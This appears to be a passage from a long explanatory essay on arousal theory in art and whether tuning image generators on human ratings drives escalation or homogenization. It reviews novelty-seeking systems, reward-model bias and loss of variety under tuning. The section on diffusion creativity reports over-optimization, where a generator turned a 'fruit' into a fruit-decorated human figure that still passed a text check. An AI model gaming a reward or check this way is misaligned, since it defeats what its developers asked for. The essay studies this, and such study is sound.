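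The study doesn't rule out habituation, because bored listeners might also welcome a contrast, and it counted releases without measuring how listeners felt. But it found turnover, and its test didn't require the new style to have more arousal potential. A style can oppose the dominant one by being quieter or plainer.

### Traditions that stood still or became simpler

Ancient Egyptian painting changed extremely slowly, which is a problem for a theory that all audiences tire of familiar art. Martindale replied that much of it was sealed in tombs, where nobody could see it and tire of it. His reply is reasonable, and it implies that art people see more often should change faster. This could be tested by checking whether living-room furniture changes faster than bedroom furniture.

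Martindale's theory does not help explain Chinese painting. The critic of the Beethoven analysis quotes the historian Joseph Levenson, who described how painters under the Qing dynasty worked in old styles for generations without fear of imitation. In 1692 Wang Hui was happy to write on a landscape that it was a copy of a copy of a Song dynasty original. Levenson concluded that an art form is exhausted when its practitioners think it is, and that outside circumstances lead them to think so.

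The same blog post quotes another historian, Marshall Hodgson, on classical Arabic poetry, which fits half of Martindale's theory very well. Critics insisted on the old forms but still wanted novelty, so poets turned to more far-fetched similes and more obscure references. In Hodgson's account, this reached its height with al-Mutanabbi in the tenth century, and poets who tried to go further sometimes looked absurd. Under Martindale's theory, a new style should have followed, but the critics' authority over the form largely prevented it, and serious poetry stagnated.

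Upper-class women's clothes have become simpler over several centuries. Martindale answered that simpler clothes reveal more of the wearer, who makes up for the lost arousal potential, and that women now own more clothes. He attributed the decline in the arousal potential of Italian music to composers writing operas for a large popular audience. He also said that arousal potential can fall during social chaos, under political control or when a tradition has too few talented artists. Any of these explanations may be right, but with so many available after the fact, it is hard to think of a decline that would count against the theory.

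Karjus and colleagues ran a larger test on 74,028 works of art, mostly Western. They measured complexity by how far a computer could compress each image after blurring it, removing its colour or altering it in other ways. This method predicts people's judgments of complexity well for simple drawings, but less well for abstract patterns. Complexity of texture and detail fell markedly between the Impressionists and the second half of the twentieth century, when Abstract Expressionism and Pop Art became common. But complexity measured by how hard the whole image is to compress was low among Rococo portraits and rose from Impressionism onwards. Martindale could have replied that Pop Art is surprising enough to make up for its lack of detail. Still, the data show no single upward trend like the one he found in poetry.

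Some independent work is consistent with Martindale's theory. In *Increase of Complexity from Classical Greek to Latin Poetry*, Mansilla and Bush found that Latin poets used more complex rhythms than Greek poets writing in the same metre, though differences between the two languages may explain part of this. In *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, Kozbelt (2021) considers the theory unmatched in range and rigour, regrets that researchers now neglect it, and wants them to test it again on modern datasets. He adds that Martindale expected disorder to keep growing only until the high arts could no longer communicate with an audience.

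British poetry shows a long rise on Martindale's measure, but the case for a universal law is weak, and nobody has shown that tired readers caused the rise.

### Artists have rivals and generators have raters

A poet who copies a famous poem gets no credit, however much readers love the original. Kozbelt describes artists as trying to outdo their predecessors and contemporaries. The usual reward model, by contrast, favors outputs that the average rater would like, and it gives a generator no extra reward for standing out from its competitors.

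An artist can also do well by pleasing a minority. A painter whose strange pictures appealed to three people in ten would be a great success, but by the formula above, tuning can almost eliminate a picture that gets the same share of raters' choices. Competition also gives artists a reason to differ from one another, so a tradition can stay varied while its average moves.

Martindale's explanation of Italian music suggests that a generator's raters would also demand less escalation than poets demand of each other. He expected art to change faster when artists work mainly for other artists, who like more complex and surprising work than the public does and see more of it, so they tire sooner. Most raters probably have more in common with the opera audience than with poets.

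If habituation alone caused the rise in British poetry, a generator that keeps learning from its long-term users should escalate too. But if rivalry among poets was the main cause, tired raters may not be enough to make a generator escalate, and the developer would have to reward departures from familiar styles directly, as the developers of the art generator *CAN* (2017) set out to do.

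## Generators designed around novelty and arousal

Researchers rewarded image generators for novelty long before developers tuned them on human ratings. Several of these systems are based directly on the work of Berlyne and Martindale, so they show how arousal theory affects images when it is built into the program. They also show that the theory leaves the designer to decide what counts as novel and whether the system keeps track of what it has already produced.

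### Software agents that lose interest

In 2001, Rob Saunders and John Gero built the Digital Clockwork Muse, a simulated art world named after Martindale's book. Its artists are small programs called agents, which breed pictures, score them and send the best ones to each other. *A Training-Free Novelty Detection Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Social Creativity Simulations* (Motz, Verhoef and Saunders, 2026) extended it to populations of 50 to 250 agents.

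In their version, each picture is 32 pixels square and comes from a formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour. On every turn, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It breeds a new formula by inserting part of one formula into another and adding small random changes. The parents come from its current formula and its memory of earlier ones.
2. It compares the new picture with up to 1,000 pictures in its memory. The further the picture is from the 15 most similar ones, the higher its novelty score, which runs from 0 to 1.
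3. It converts the novelty score into an interest score using an inverted-U curve.
4. If the interest score is among the top fifth of recent scores, it sends the picture to a few agents picked at random.
5. Each recipient scores the picture against its own memory. A high enough score puts the picture in a public collection, and a recipient that scores it above its own current picture adopts it.

The interest score for a picture with novelty x is

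H(x) = R(x) − 1.2 × P(x)

where R is a reward for novelty and P a punishment for too much of it. Both are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, but R rises earlier. For an agent with a preferred novelty of 0.5, R reaches its halfway point at 0.3 and P at 0.7. A picture with a novelty of 0.1 then scores 0.09, one at 0.5 scores 0.80, and one at 0.9 scores −0.09.

The designer chooses where the inverted U peaks. *Generating Persuasive Visual Storylines for Promotional Videos* (2019) uses a similar formula with six numbers to set: the height, slope and position of each of its two S-shaped curves. Because the inverted U is built into these simulations, their results can't be evidence for it.

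Agents habituate because each one rescores its current picture before every turn, and the score drops if similar pictures have built up in its memory. An agent whose average interest falls into the lowest tenth of the population looks at a random picture from the public collection and switches to that picture if it scores higher than the agent's current one.

The agents were programmed to prefer an average novelty level of 0.5, but the pictures they produced averaged only 0.30 to 0.35, because breeding reuses material that an agent already has. Agents with a low preferred level could easily satisfy themselves, so they sent out several times as many pictures as the novelty-seekers. The novelty-seekers' pictures were much more likely to be accepted, but the low-novelty agents still supplied most of the accepted pictures. The agents' limited ability to produce novel pictures therefore restricted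 the effect of their demand for novelty. Escalation slowed in the worked example above for much the same reason.

This design favors turnover in styles, which probably doesn't count as escalation. An agent habituates to particular pictures, but its preferred level of novelty never changes, and it measures novelty only against its own memory. Any steady supply of different pictures will therefore sustain its interest, even if they are no more complex or intense than the old ones. Its memory also discards the oldest entries, so a style that has dropped out of memory can become novel again.

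Motz and colleagues did not measure whether the pictures became more complex, so their results can't show whether escalation occurred. They also rescaled every novelty score against the latest 10,000 scores, which would hide a slow rise. Escalation would require something like drifting preferences, which they suggest as a future extension.

The original simulation also produced cliques, groups of agents that exchanged pictures mainly among themselves while the groups' styles diverged. If real audiences split this way, a population could sustain several styles even though each group's taste was narrow. However, according to *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems* (Motz, 2025), the early simulations had at most about 20 agents and needed artificial constraints to produce cliques. Motz tried populations of 20 to 500 agents without those constraints.

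To detect cliques, Motz used modularity, a score that is high when most links fall within groups rather than between them. Motz counted a clique structure as stable if the score stayed above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps, and no population met this criterion. Modularity peaked at no more than 0.37 near the start and settled below 0.1 after about 2,000 steps. It had also fallen below 0.1 in a population of 100 agents that looked like four neat clusters on a network diagram late in the run. The score was lowest in a control run where all agents had the same preferred novelty, so differences in taste probably encourage some grouping. But agents picked their recipients at random, which gave groups little chance to last.

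The art generator in *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) keeps a pool of concepts, combines them into prompts and scores the novelty of the results. It drops any concept that goes several generations in a row without beating its own best score. Because equalling an earlier success is not enough, this rule pushes for escalation in novelty much more directly than the Digital Clockwork Muse does. However, the designers wrote the rule, so the pressure to escalate does not depend on an audience getting bored.

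### Paintings that fit no known style

Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced Creative Adversarial Networks in 2017 and had people rate the images it produced. It builds on an older kind of system in which two networks train against each other. A generator makes pictures from random numbers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real paintings. In the older design, training rewards the generator for pictures that the discriminator accepts as real, so the generator learns to imitate existing art.

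Following Martindale, Elgammal and colleagues wanted their generator to make pictures that were novel, but not too novel. They kept the signal for whether a picture was art and added a second signal for style. For this, the discriminator learned to sort 75,753 paintings into 25 styles, including Baroque, Impressionism and Pop Art. Training then penalised the generator for any picture whose style was easy to identify, so it had to make pictures that passed for art but belonged to no particular movement.

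The style-ambiguity loss, as they call this penalty, is

L = −Σ [ (1/K) log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − pₖ) ]

where K is the number of styles, pₖ is the probability that the discriminator gives to style k, and Σ means adding up over all the styles. The penalty is smallest when every style gets the same probability. With 25 styles, that means 4 per cent each and a penalty of about 4.2. If one style gets 50 per cent and the others share the rest equally, the penalty is only 4.9, but at 99 per cent it is 11.9. The loss mostly punishes pictures that clearly belong to one style.

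In the first human experiment in *CAN*, 18 people rated the system's pictures 3.2 out of 5 for liking, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary adversarial network. This was a generous comparison, because the ordinary network's pictures were only 64 pixels square before enlargement and CAN's were 256. The second experiment used 256-pixel pictures from both and asked about several sources of arousal potential. It also included paintings by Abstract Expressionists and works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. Ten people rated each picture from 1 to 5:

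| Pictures | Liking | Novelty | Surprise | Ambiguity | Complexity | Judged to be by an artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.13 | 3.54 | 3.34 | 75% |
| Ordinary network | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionists | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.90 | 85% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.36 | 2.79 | 2.46 | 48% |

At equal resolution, the difference in liking almost disappeared. People rated CAN's pictures as more novel, ambiguous and complex than the ordinary network's, but by less than 0.2 points, and as slightly less surprising.

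In another experiment, 21 people rated CAN's pictures as more intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring than both sets of human art. Elgammal and colleagues had expected the opposite. They leave open what the preference for CAN's pictures over the Art Basel works means, but suggest that the raters may have had old-fashioned taste.

The cleanest test of the ambiguity loss compared CAN with a version that learned about styles but had no penalty for producing images that fit one. Art history students who saw pictures from the two side by side picked CAN's as more novel 59 per cent of the time and as more appealing 60 per cent of the time. The loss seems to work, but its effect is modest.

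The loss may also have narrowed the subject matter. Without it, the system produced hazy portraits, landscapes, buildings and religious scenes. With it, the pictures had no recognisable figures and many looked abstract. Elgammal and colleagues treat this as a sign of novelty. But it also looks like the start of a house style, because the easiest way to avoid 25 known styles may be to keep making the same sort of abstract picture. They did not measure variety, so this is a guess.

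CAN does not habituate, because it measures novelty against a fixed set of style labels for old paintings. The thousandth abstract swirl gets the same low penalty as the first. Elgammal and colleagues describe, in general terms, an agent that keeps adding new art to its memory, but they trained the network they tested on one fixed collection. To make CAN habituate, they would have had to add its pictures to the training set under a new style label and keep retraining. A follow-up, *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (2024), calls stylistic ambiguity a proxy for novelty. The proxy is reasonable for a viewer who knows the old styles and has never seen a CAN picture, but it becomes poor once that viewer has seen hundreds.

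### Inverted-U curves fitted to generated pictures

If people's liking for generated pictures follows an inverted U, a designer could look for the peak and aim for it. Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018) tried this with clothes in *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks*. They trained generators on 4,157 photographs of garments and added penalties for fitting a known shape or texture. Some generators used CAN's loss, which treats each category separately, and others used a version that compares all the probabilities together with a uniform distribution.

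For each generator, five people rated each of 800 pictures. A plain adversarial network scored 3.22 out of 5 for overall liking, compared with 3.33 to 3.47 with CAN's loss and up to 3.78 with the new loss. Sbai and colleagues plotted each generator's liking score against the average distance between its pictures and the most similar training photographs. Liking peaked at a middle distance, and they describe the result as an empirical version of the Wundt curve.

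There are good reasons to doubt this reading. Sbai and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can be far from every training photograph because it is original or because it is a mess. The plain network's pictures were the furthest from the photographs, yet people rated them lowest for novelty of shape. People may therefore have disliked the pictures on the right-hand side of the curve because the clothes were badly made, not because they were overstimulating. When the researchers grouped pictures by distance, people most liked the group closest to the training photographs, which fits a preference for familiar clothes better than an inverted U. The ratings are also averages over five people, and Güçlütürk and colleagues found that averaging can produce an inverted U even when no individual rater's preferences follow one.

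*Imaginative Walks* (2021) repeated the exercise with generated paintings and a different reward for deviating from existing art. For one generator, 38 per cent more people gave the top rating to its pictures than to those from the unmodified version, and 18 per cent more than to those made with CAN's loss. The curve of liking against novelty again peaked at moderate deviation. But the researchers fitted a cubic, which bends easily to follow scattered points, so the peak is weak evidence unless a straight line fits clearly worse.

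### Pushing pictures towards the improbable

Elgammal returned to the problem in January 2026 with a modern text-to-image model. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, define the arousal potential of a picture x as

−log P(x|M)

where M is a statistical model of what the viewer has seen before. The less probable the picture, the higher its arousal potential. Nobody can record everything a viewer has seen, so they use the generator's own habits as a stand-in. For a request such as "a photo of a vehicle", they generate 5,000 numerical descriptions of pictures and fit a bell curve in 50 dimensions. Further training then pushes new pictures towards the thin outer parts of the curve.

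The tuning formula from earlier shows what a reward like this tends to do. Song and Elgammal do not use the penalty in that formula, but putting −log p(y) in place of the reward gives

q(y) = p(y)^(1 − 1/β) / Z

If the base model produces one picture nine times as often as another, the ratio falls to three to one at β = 2, and the two pictures become equally common at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the rarer picture becomes nine times as common as the other. A moderate reward for improbability therefore increases variety, whereas the rewards in the earlier examples left it unchanged or reduced it. A strong reward makes the generator favor whatever is rarest, including nonsense.

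If the base model's intensities follow a bell curve and β is 2, the variance doubles but the mean stays the same. If the developer then recalculated the probabilities from the latest outputs, as though viewers had got used to them, another round would double the variance again without changing the mean. Boredom with common outputs spreads the results toward both weaker and stronger intensities, so escalation requires some further reason to prefer the stronger ones.

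Because some improbable pictures are nonsense, Song and Elgammal add two safeguards. One penalizes pictures that drift too far from the text of the request. The other renders a picture every 25 steps and uses a vision-language model to check whether it still shows, for example, a fruit. When they removed this check, the "fruit" turned into a human figure decorated with small fruit, which still satisfied the text safeguard. This over-optimization occurred without any viewer fatigue.

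To test the inverted U, Song and Elgammal switched off both safeguards and trained the model on one subject, aliens, in five separate runs. People rated the creativity of pictures from different points in training on a scale from 0 to 5, where 1 meant a boring, default alien and 0 meant the picture no longer belonged to the category. As training went on, ratings rose to about 3, then 4, and finally fell to 0. Song and Elgammal conclude that this pattern validates the arousal curve.

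A score of 0 means "not an alien", so the final collapse shows that people stopped recognising the subject. They may also have found the pictures overwhelming, but the scale can't separate the two. The rise is also less surprising than it looks, because people were rating creativity, not liking. In an initial experiment in *Estimating Image Creativity* (Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam, 2026), 11 people rated 45 images from the web, and the ratings for novelty and creativity had a correlation of 0.71. If people largely mean novelty when they say creativity, making pictures less typical will raise the score whether or not anyone likes them better.

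Aliens are also an unusual subject because nobody knows what a correct one looks like, so a model can change an alien a great deal before people reject it. With chairs, the collapse might come much sooner. One of the five runs went off course, which Song and Elgammal attribute to the unpredictability of the process. They collected more than 6,000 ratings from over 600 people across all their surveys, but do not report how many of them rated the aliens.

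A side result is more relevant to escalation. In one variant, the researchers trained only the word "creative" in the prompt, and the pictures tended to become vivid and colourful. They explain that strong colour is an efficient way to move away from typical pictures, and warn that relying on it may limit variety. So a reward for improbability can make pictures brighter and more alike, which looks very much like escalation and homogenization together, even though no viewer has habituated.

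### Programmed boredom and human boredom

The audience in the Digital Clockwork Muse habituates, but it includes no people. CAN and the diffusion experiment had human raters, but both systems used fixed measures of novelty, and nobody tested whether the raters' taste shifted as they saw more of the pictures. None of these systems had a generator that learned from people who could grow tired of its output.

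The simulations show that habituation, once programmed in, is enough to keep pictures changing, so the mechanism is at least coherent. But the programmer also chose how quickly the agents' interest fades and their preferred level of novelty. Predicting how real raters behave would require knowing these values for people, and the repeated-listening experiments described earlier are better evidence of them than the simulations are.

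These systems also make it harder to identify escalation in commercial generators. A developer worried about sameness may add a reward for novelty or diversity, which may make the outputs stranger or more vivid with each version. An observer would have to find out what the developer was rewarding before attributing the change to users' boredom.

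## Image generators asked for unpolished pictures

Developers usually tune image generators on records of what people like, without adding a reward for novelty. Requesting pictures that most people would rate badly is one way to test how strongly this tuning pulls the results towards popular taste. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked generators for blurred, murky, disordered or sorrowful pictures and checked whether the results followed the request or came out conventionally beautiful. They note that artists have long wanted such pictures. The Dadaists, for example, used deliberate ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War.

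### Requests for blur, muddy colour and grief

Guo and colleagues started with 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four of twelve visual qualities, including clarity, brightness, realism and emotion. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for results that raters usually mark down, such as blur or grief. Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewrite.

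The language model that wrote the requests also judged which picture in each pair fitted the rewritten caption better. This could have biased the results, so the researchers compared its judgments with people's and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Each comparison is between two pictures from the same generator, so a generator doesn't score higher for always making ugly pictures.

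DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux Dev tuned further for general appeal and for matching the prompt, did notably badly. About 64 per cent of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did.

The table shows how far each generator moved away from popular taste when asked to. The reward model that Ma, Shui and colleagues introduced in *HPSv3* (2025) scored both pictures against the ordinary caption, so a low score for the unpolished picture suggests that the generator followed the instruction.

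| Generator | Tuned for | Ordinary picture | Unpolished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | probably general appeal | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | general appeal and matching the prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | one team's taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | (base model) | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground v2.5 | general appeal | 11.3 | 7.1 |
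| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | (base model) | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | general appeal | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | (closed model) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

In the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families, tuning for general appeal raised scores by about 1.7 points for ordinary pictures and by about 4 points when the user asked for unpolished ones. Playground scored nearly 3 points higher than its base model, Stable Diffusion XL, on both kinds of picture, so asking for an unpolished picture changed its score by about as much as it changed the base model's.

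The judge's verdicts don't always match these scores. In its verdicts, Playground followed the requests less often than its base model, but there was no significant difference for the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore, another reward model. Even a slight advantage over the ordinary picture counted as a success, so a picture could pass because it was a little blurred, even if it was much glossier than the base model's version.

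Nano Banana, from Google, largely avoids the effect. Its ordinary pictures scored about as well as Flux Dev's, but when asked for unpolished pictures, it produced the ones with the lowest scores of all. Guo and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPT-Image also handles both kinds of request well. A generator can therefore make pleasing pictures by default and still make other kinds when asked. Both models are closed, so outsiders can't tell whether their developers tuned them less on taste, trained them more on following instructions or did something else.

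In a separate test of emotion, the researchers wrote 30 neutral descriptions of a person and inserted "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" into each. An image-matching program scored how well each face showed the requested emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four emotions. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.36 for sadness, 0.33 for fear and 0.27 for anger. An angry or frightened face is usually more arousing than a contented one, so in this respect the tuning had the opposite effect to escalation.

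### A reward model that gives the wrong picture the higher score

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models. They gave each model pairs of pictures with the rewritten caption and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that the judge had found more fitting. HPSv3 had an accuracy of 0.381, worse than guessing. BLIP-L, which was trained to match pictures with text but not tuned on preferences, reached 0.965.

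The accuracy figures and the accompanying F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, imply that the unpolished picture was the right answer in at least roughly nine in ten pairs. A program that always chose the unpolished picture would therefore also have done very well, so the test is weak evidence of how finely BLIP-L can judge. It is still good evidence of a bias in HPSv3, which gave the polished picture the higher score about six times in ten.

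Other reward models did much better. PickScore reached 0.851, about the same as the chatbot GPT-5-Chat, and ImageReward reached 0.762. But when asked for unpolished pictures, the generator tuned on PickScore still made much glossier ones than its base model did. A reward model that usually ranks two given pictures correctly can still push a generator towards gloss, because tuning searches beyond existing pictures for whatever scores highest.

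HPSv3 also gave low scores to human work. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, film damage, extreme exposure and similar effects, and had a generator make a clean picture of each subject. Even when the caption specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3. That score would rank them below nine of the eleven image generators on the leaderboard that Ma and colleagues published, between Stable Diffusion 3 at 5.31 and Hunyuan at 8.19. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The comparison is rough, because HPSv3 scored the paintings against captions written by a language model and the generators against a different set of prompts. Ma and colleagues had also used photographs, not paintings, to represent the top of the quality range. Still, tuning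 a generator on HPSv3 would move it away from much of the art in museums.

### How HPSv3's training data lose minority taste

Some of this bias was intended. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to weigh detail, artistry and beauty as well as how closely a picture matched its text. A reward model trained on such choices will mark down a blurred picture even if the prompt asked for blur.

Ma and colleagues narrowed the data further by how they selected annotators and pairs. Twenty professional artists first rated 600 pairs of pictures, and annotators could join the project only if they agreed with the artists on at least 16 of 20 of those pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then compared each new pair, and Ma and colleagues kept it for training only if they were at least 95 per cent confident in the result. For one pair that qualified, eight of nine annotators agreed.

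Suppose seven out of ten annotators prefer a glossy portrait and three prefer a grainy one. This pair would presumably fail the test, and the reward model would never learn that a sizeable minority likes grain. The pairs that pass have an almost unanimous winner, and are more likely to contain a good picture and a plainly bad one than two pictures that appeal to different tastes.

Split votes also train a reward model to give two pictures similar scores. In the standard method, a seven-to-three split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85, and a nineteen-to-one split to a gap of about 2.9. If the base model makes both pictures equally often and β is 0.25, tuning makes the favoured picture about 30 times as common as the other in the first case and about 130,000 times as common in the second. A reward model that learns mainly from lopsided votes may overestimate the gap where people's tastes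 differ, and tuning would then magnify the error.

Only 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs in HPSv3's final training set passed through the filter that Guo and colleagues blame for discarding unconventional preferences. They are wrong to write that training used only pairs that passed it. A model trained on hand-picked examples selected another 250,000 pairs from an older dataset. The remaining 620,000 were random samples from two other collections and choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney. These could include minority tastes. Training the same reward model with and without the filter, then repeating the tests on unpolished pictures, would show how much the filter matters.

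### Why scoring pictures separately narrows them

Guo and colleagues had each generator make one picture per request, so they measured whether it followed requests but not how much its pictures varied. A generator could follow every request for a grim picture and still produce the same grim picture each time. Measuring homogenization requires comparing many pictures made from the same request.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, offer an explanation for the fall in variety that doesn't require a biased reward model. They studied GRPO, a common tuning method in which the generator makes a batch of pictures for one prompt and the reward model scores each picture separately. Training then makes pictures that scored above the batch's average more likely and the others less likely.

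Suppose the pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, such as oil paintings, stock photographs and snapshots. Let wₖ be the share of pictures of kind k, rₖ their average score and r̄ the average score of all the pictures. Liu and colleagues describe the change in each share during training as

dwₖ/dt = wₖ × (rₖ − r̄)

A kind of image that scores slightly above average becomes more common, which raises the overall average and makes it harder for other kinds to stay above it. Eventually only the highest-scoring kind remains. For example, if a generator starts with equal numbers of oil paintings and snapshots, scoring 0.6 and 0.5 on average, the paintings outnumber the snapshots by about 150 to 1 after 50 units of training time.

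As with repeated picking, the tuning formula with β = 1/t gives the result after time t. In practice, GRPO can magnify small score differences further, because it divides each score's distance from the average by the scores' standard deviation, which is small when all the pictures in a batch score about the same.

DiverseGRPO addresses homogenization by making each picture's reward depend on the other pictures in its batch. It uses a program called DreamSim to estimate how different each pair of pictures would look to a person, then sorts the batch into clusters of similar pictures. Each picture gets a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures in the batch and n is the number in its cluster. If a batch of 16 has one cluster of 12 similar portraits and another of 4 unusual ones, each of the 12 gets a bonus of 1.15 and each of the 4 gets a bonus of 2. The method multiplies the bonus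 by 0.7 and adds it to the picture's quality score.

The bonus works partly like a viewer's boredom, since a picture receives less reward when it has many near-copies. But it depends only on the current batch, so the generator can keep making the same varied mixture indefinitely. It encourages variety within each batch without pushing the average in any direction.

Liu and colleagues also changed the penalty that keeps the generator close to its base model. These generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, settling the layout early and the details late. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the total change in variety, but the usual penalty is weakest during those steps. DiverseGRPO applies a stronger penalty to the first four steps and none to the rest.

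Across three combinations of generator and reward model, the researchers' method made pictures from the same prompt differ from each other by 14 to 19 per cent more than ordinary tuning did, at nearly the same quality scores. They left the usual penalty out of the ordinary version because it slowed improvement, which probably made that version easier to beat. They compared only tuned generators, so these figures don't show how much variety the base model had.

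### How much variety tuning removes

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* makes that comparison and also reruns DiverseGRPO. The table gives its results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned on PickScore. The DreamSim column shows how much pictures from the same prompt differ in appearance. The Vendi score is roughly the number of completely different pictures that would have the same variety. The reward is PickScore rescaled from 0 to 1.

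| Version | DreamSim | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO without penalty | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

Ordinary tuning halved the Vendi score, and the standard penalty recovered little of the loss. DRIFT, the paper's proposed method, rewards a picture for differing from the rest of its batch and adds random noise to the prompt during training. On the DreamSim measure, DiverseGRPO recovered about a quarter of the lost variety and DRIFT about a third. Both methods reward DreamSim differences directly, so that measure may overstate their gains, but the Vendi score shows the same pattern.

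Among the tuned versions, those with the highest rewards have the most variety, so variety is not simply lost in exchange for a higher reward. The tuning formula describes the best generator that training could reach for a given penalty, but real training can settle too early on a few kinds of picture and miss better ones. Some of the homogenization therefore comes from a failure of the training method rather than from what raters like.

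The narrowing also occurs outside GRPO. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked a method that trains without a separate reward model and found that pictures from the same prompt became less varied as training went on.

Errors in the reward model also seem to cause some of the homogenization. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and photographic tones. It measures how much of the requested range FLUX covered before and after tuning on HPSv2.1, an older relative of HPSv3. FLUX's score for art-style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.130 with one common tuning method and to 0.044 with another. Its score for variety of photographic tone fell from 0.408 to 0.259 and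 0.168, respectively. Both tuned versions tended not to produce black-and-white pictures when asked, and they produced nearly identical faces for different descriptions.

The same experiment shows signs of over-optimization. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.361 and 0.367, while the score from a separate beauty-rating program fell from 6.42 to 6.07 and 5.89. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures and that adding "realistic" to the prompt reduced this bias. They built a more general version of this correction into the reward and tuned FLUX again. The retuned model covered art styles better than the untuned model (0.253), kept its variety of tone (0.412), and had a slightly higher beauty score (6.45).

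Tuning for appeal therefore doesn't have to narrow a generator's range, at least when the prompts specify what should differ. The corrected version also gained less on HPSv2.1 than the other two, so gentler tuning may explain some of its advantage. A generator that covers many styles on request may still produce similar pictures when a prompt leaves the style open, which is the situation in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*.

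All of these experiments used frozen ratings, so boredom among raters could not have affected the results. The earlier calculations predict this loss of variety and shift towards gloss for frozen ratings, with over-optimization adding to the gloss.

### Stock pictures without any raters

Generators can also drift towards stock images when nobody rates anything. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Neither model was trained during the loop.

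The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts. They repeated this at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all the runs fell into twelve groups of what the researchers call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

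Hintze and colleagues suggest that the models are returning to what was common in their training data, which may contain many stock and tourist photographs. Something similar happens when people pass a story or drawing along a chain from memory, because each person makes it a little more like what they expect. If they are right, a base model tends to produce familiar scenes even before anyone tunes it on ratings.

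One reason for caution is that the researchers told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms". This instruction could have made a plain photograph of an office more dramatic with each round, so it may have had some of the same effect as a rater who likes dramatic scenery. Running the loop with a request for plain, factual descriptions would show how much of the lighthouse and cathedral imagery came from this wording.

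Second, the number twelve depends on the sorting method. The researchers' procedure divides any collection into however many groups they specify, and they chose the number at which adding more groups stopped helping much. Sorting the runs at each temperature separately produced more groups than sorting all 700 together. The endpoints are much less varied than the starting prompts, but the groups still cover subjects as different as sport, food and village life.

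The researchers then repeated the loop with four generators and four describing programs. The choice of describing program accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator for only 0.2 per cent. One of the generators was a version of Playground tuned for aesthetics. Such tuning could still make the final pictures much more or less varied, because the 0.2 per cent figure measures only how fast the descriptions changed.

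## Faces that grow more attractive as tuning continues

Among the changes measured in tuned image generators, the change in portraits looks most like escalation. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tuned two generators on reward models and found that the faces became more attractive as training went on. They also tested the raters and the reward models, which makes it possible to investigate the cause of the increase.

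### How people rank faces

Forty-seven people each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated them from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set to rule out differences in image quality. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), and the effect was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't show how large the bias is. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had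 just put it first.

Faces that people found more familiar did not rank significantly higher, so mere exposure probably doesn't explain the result.

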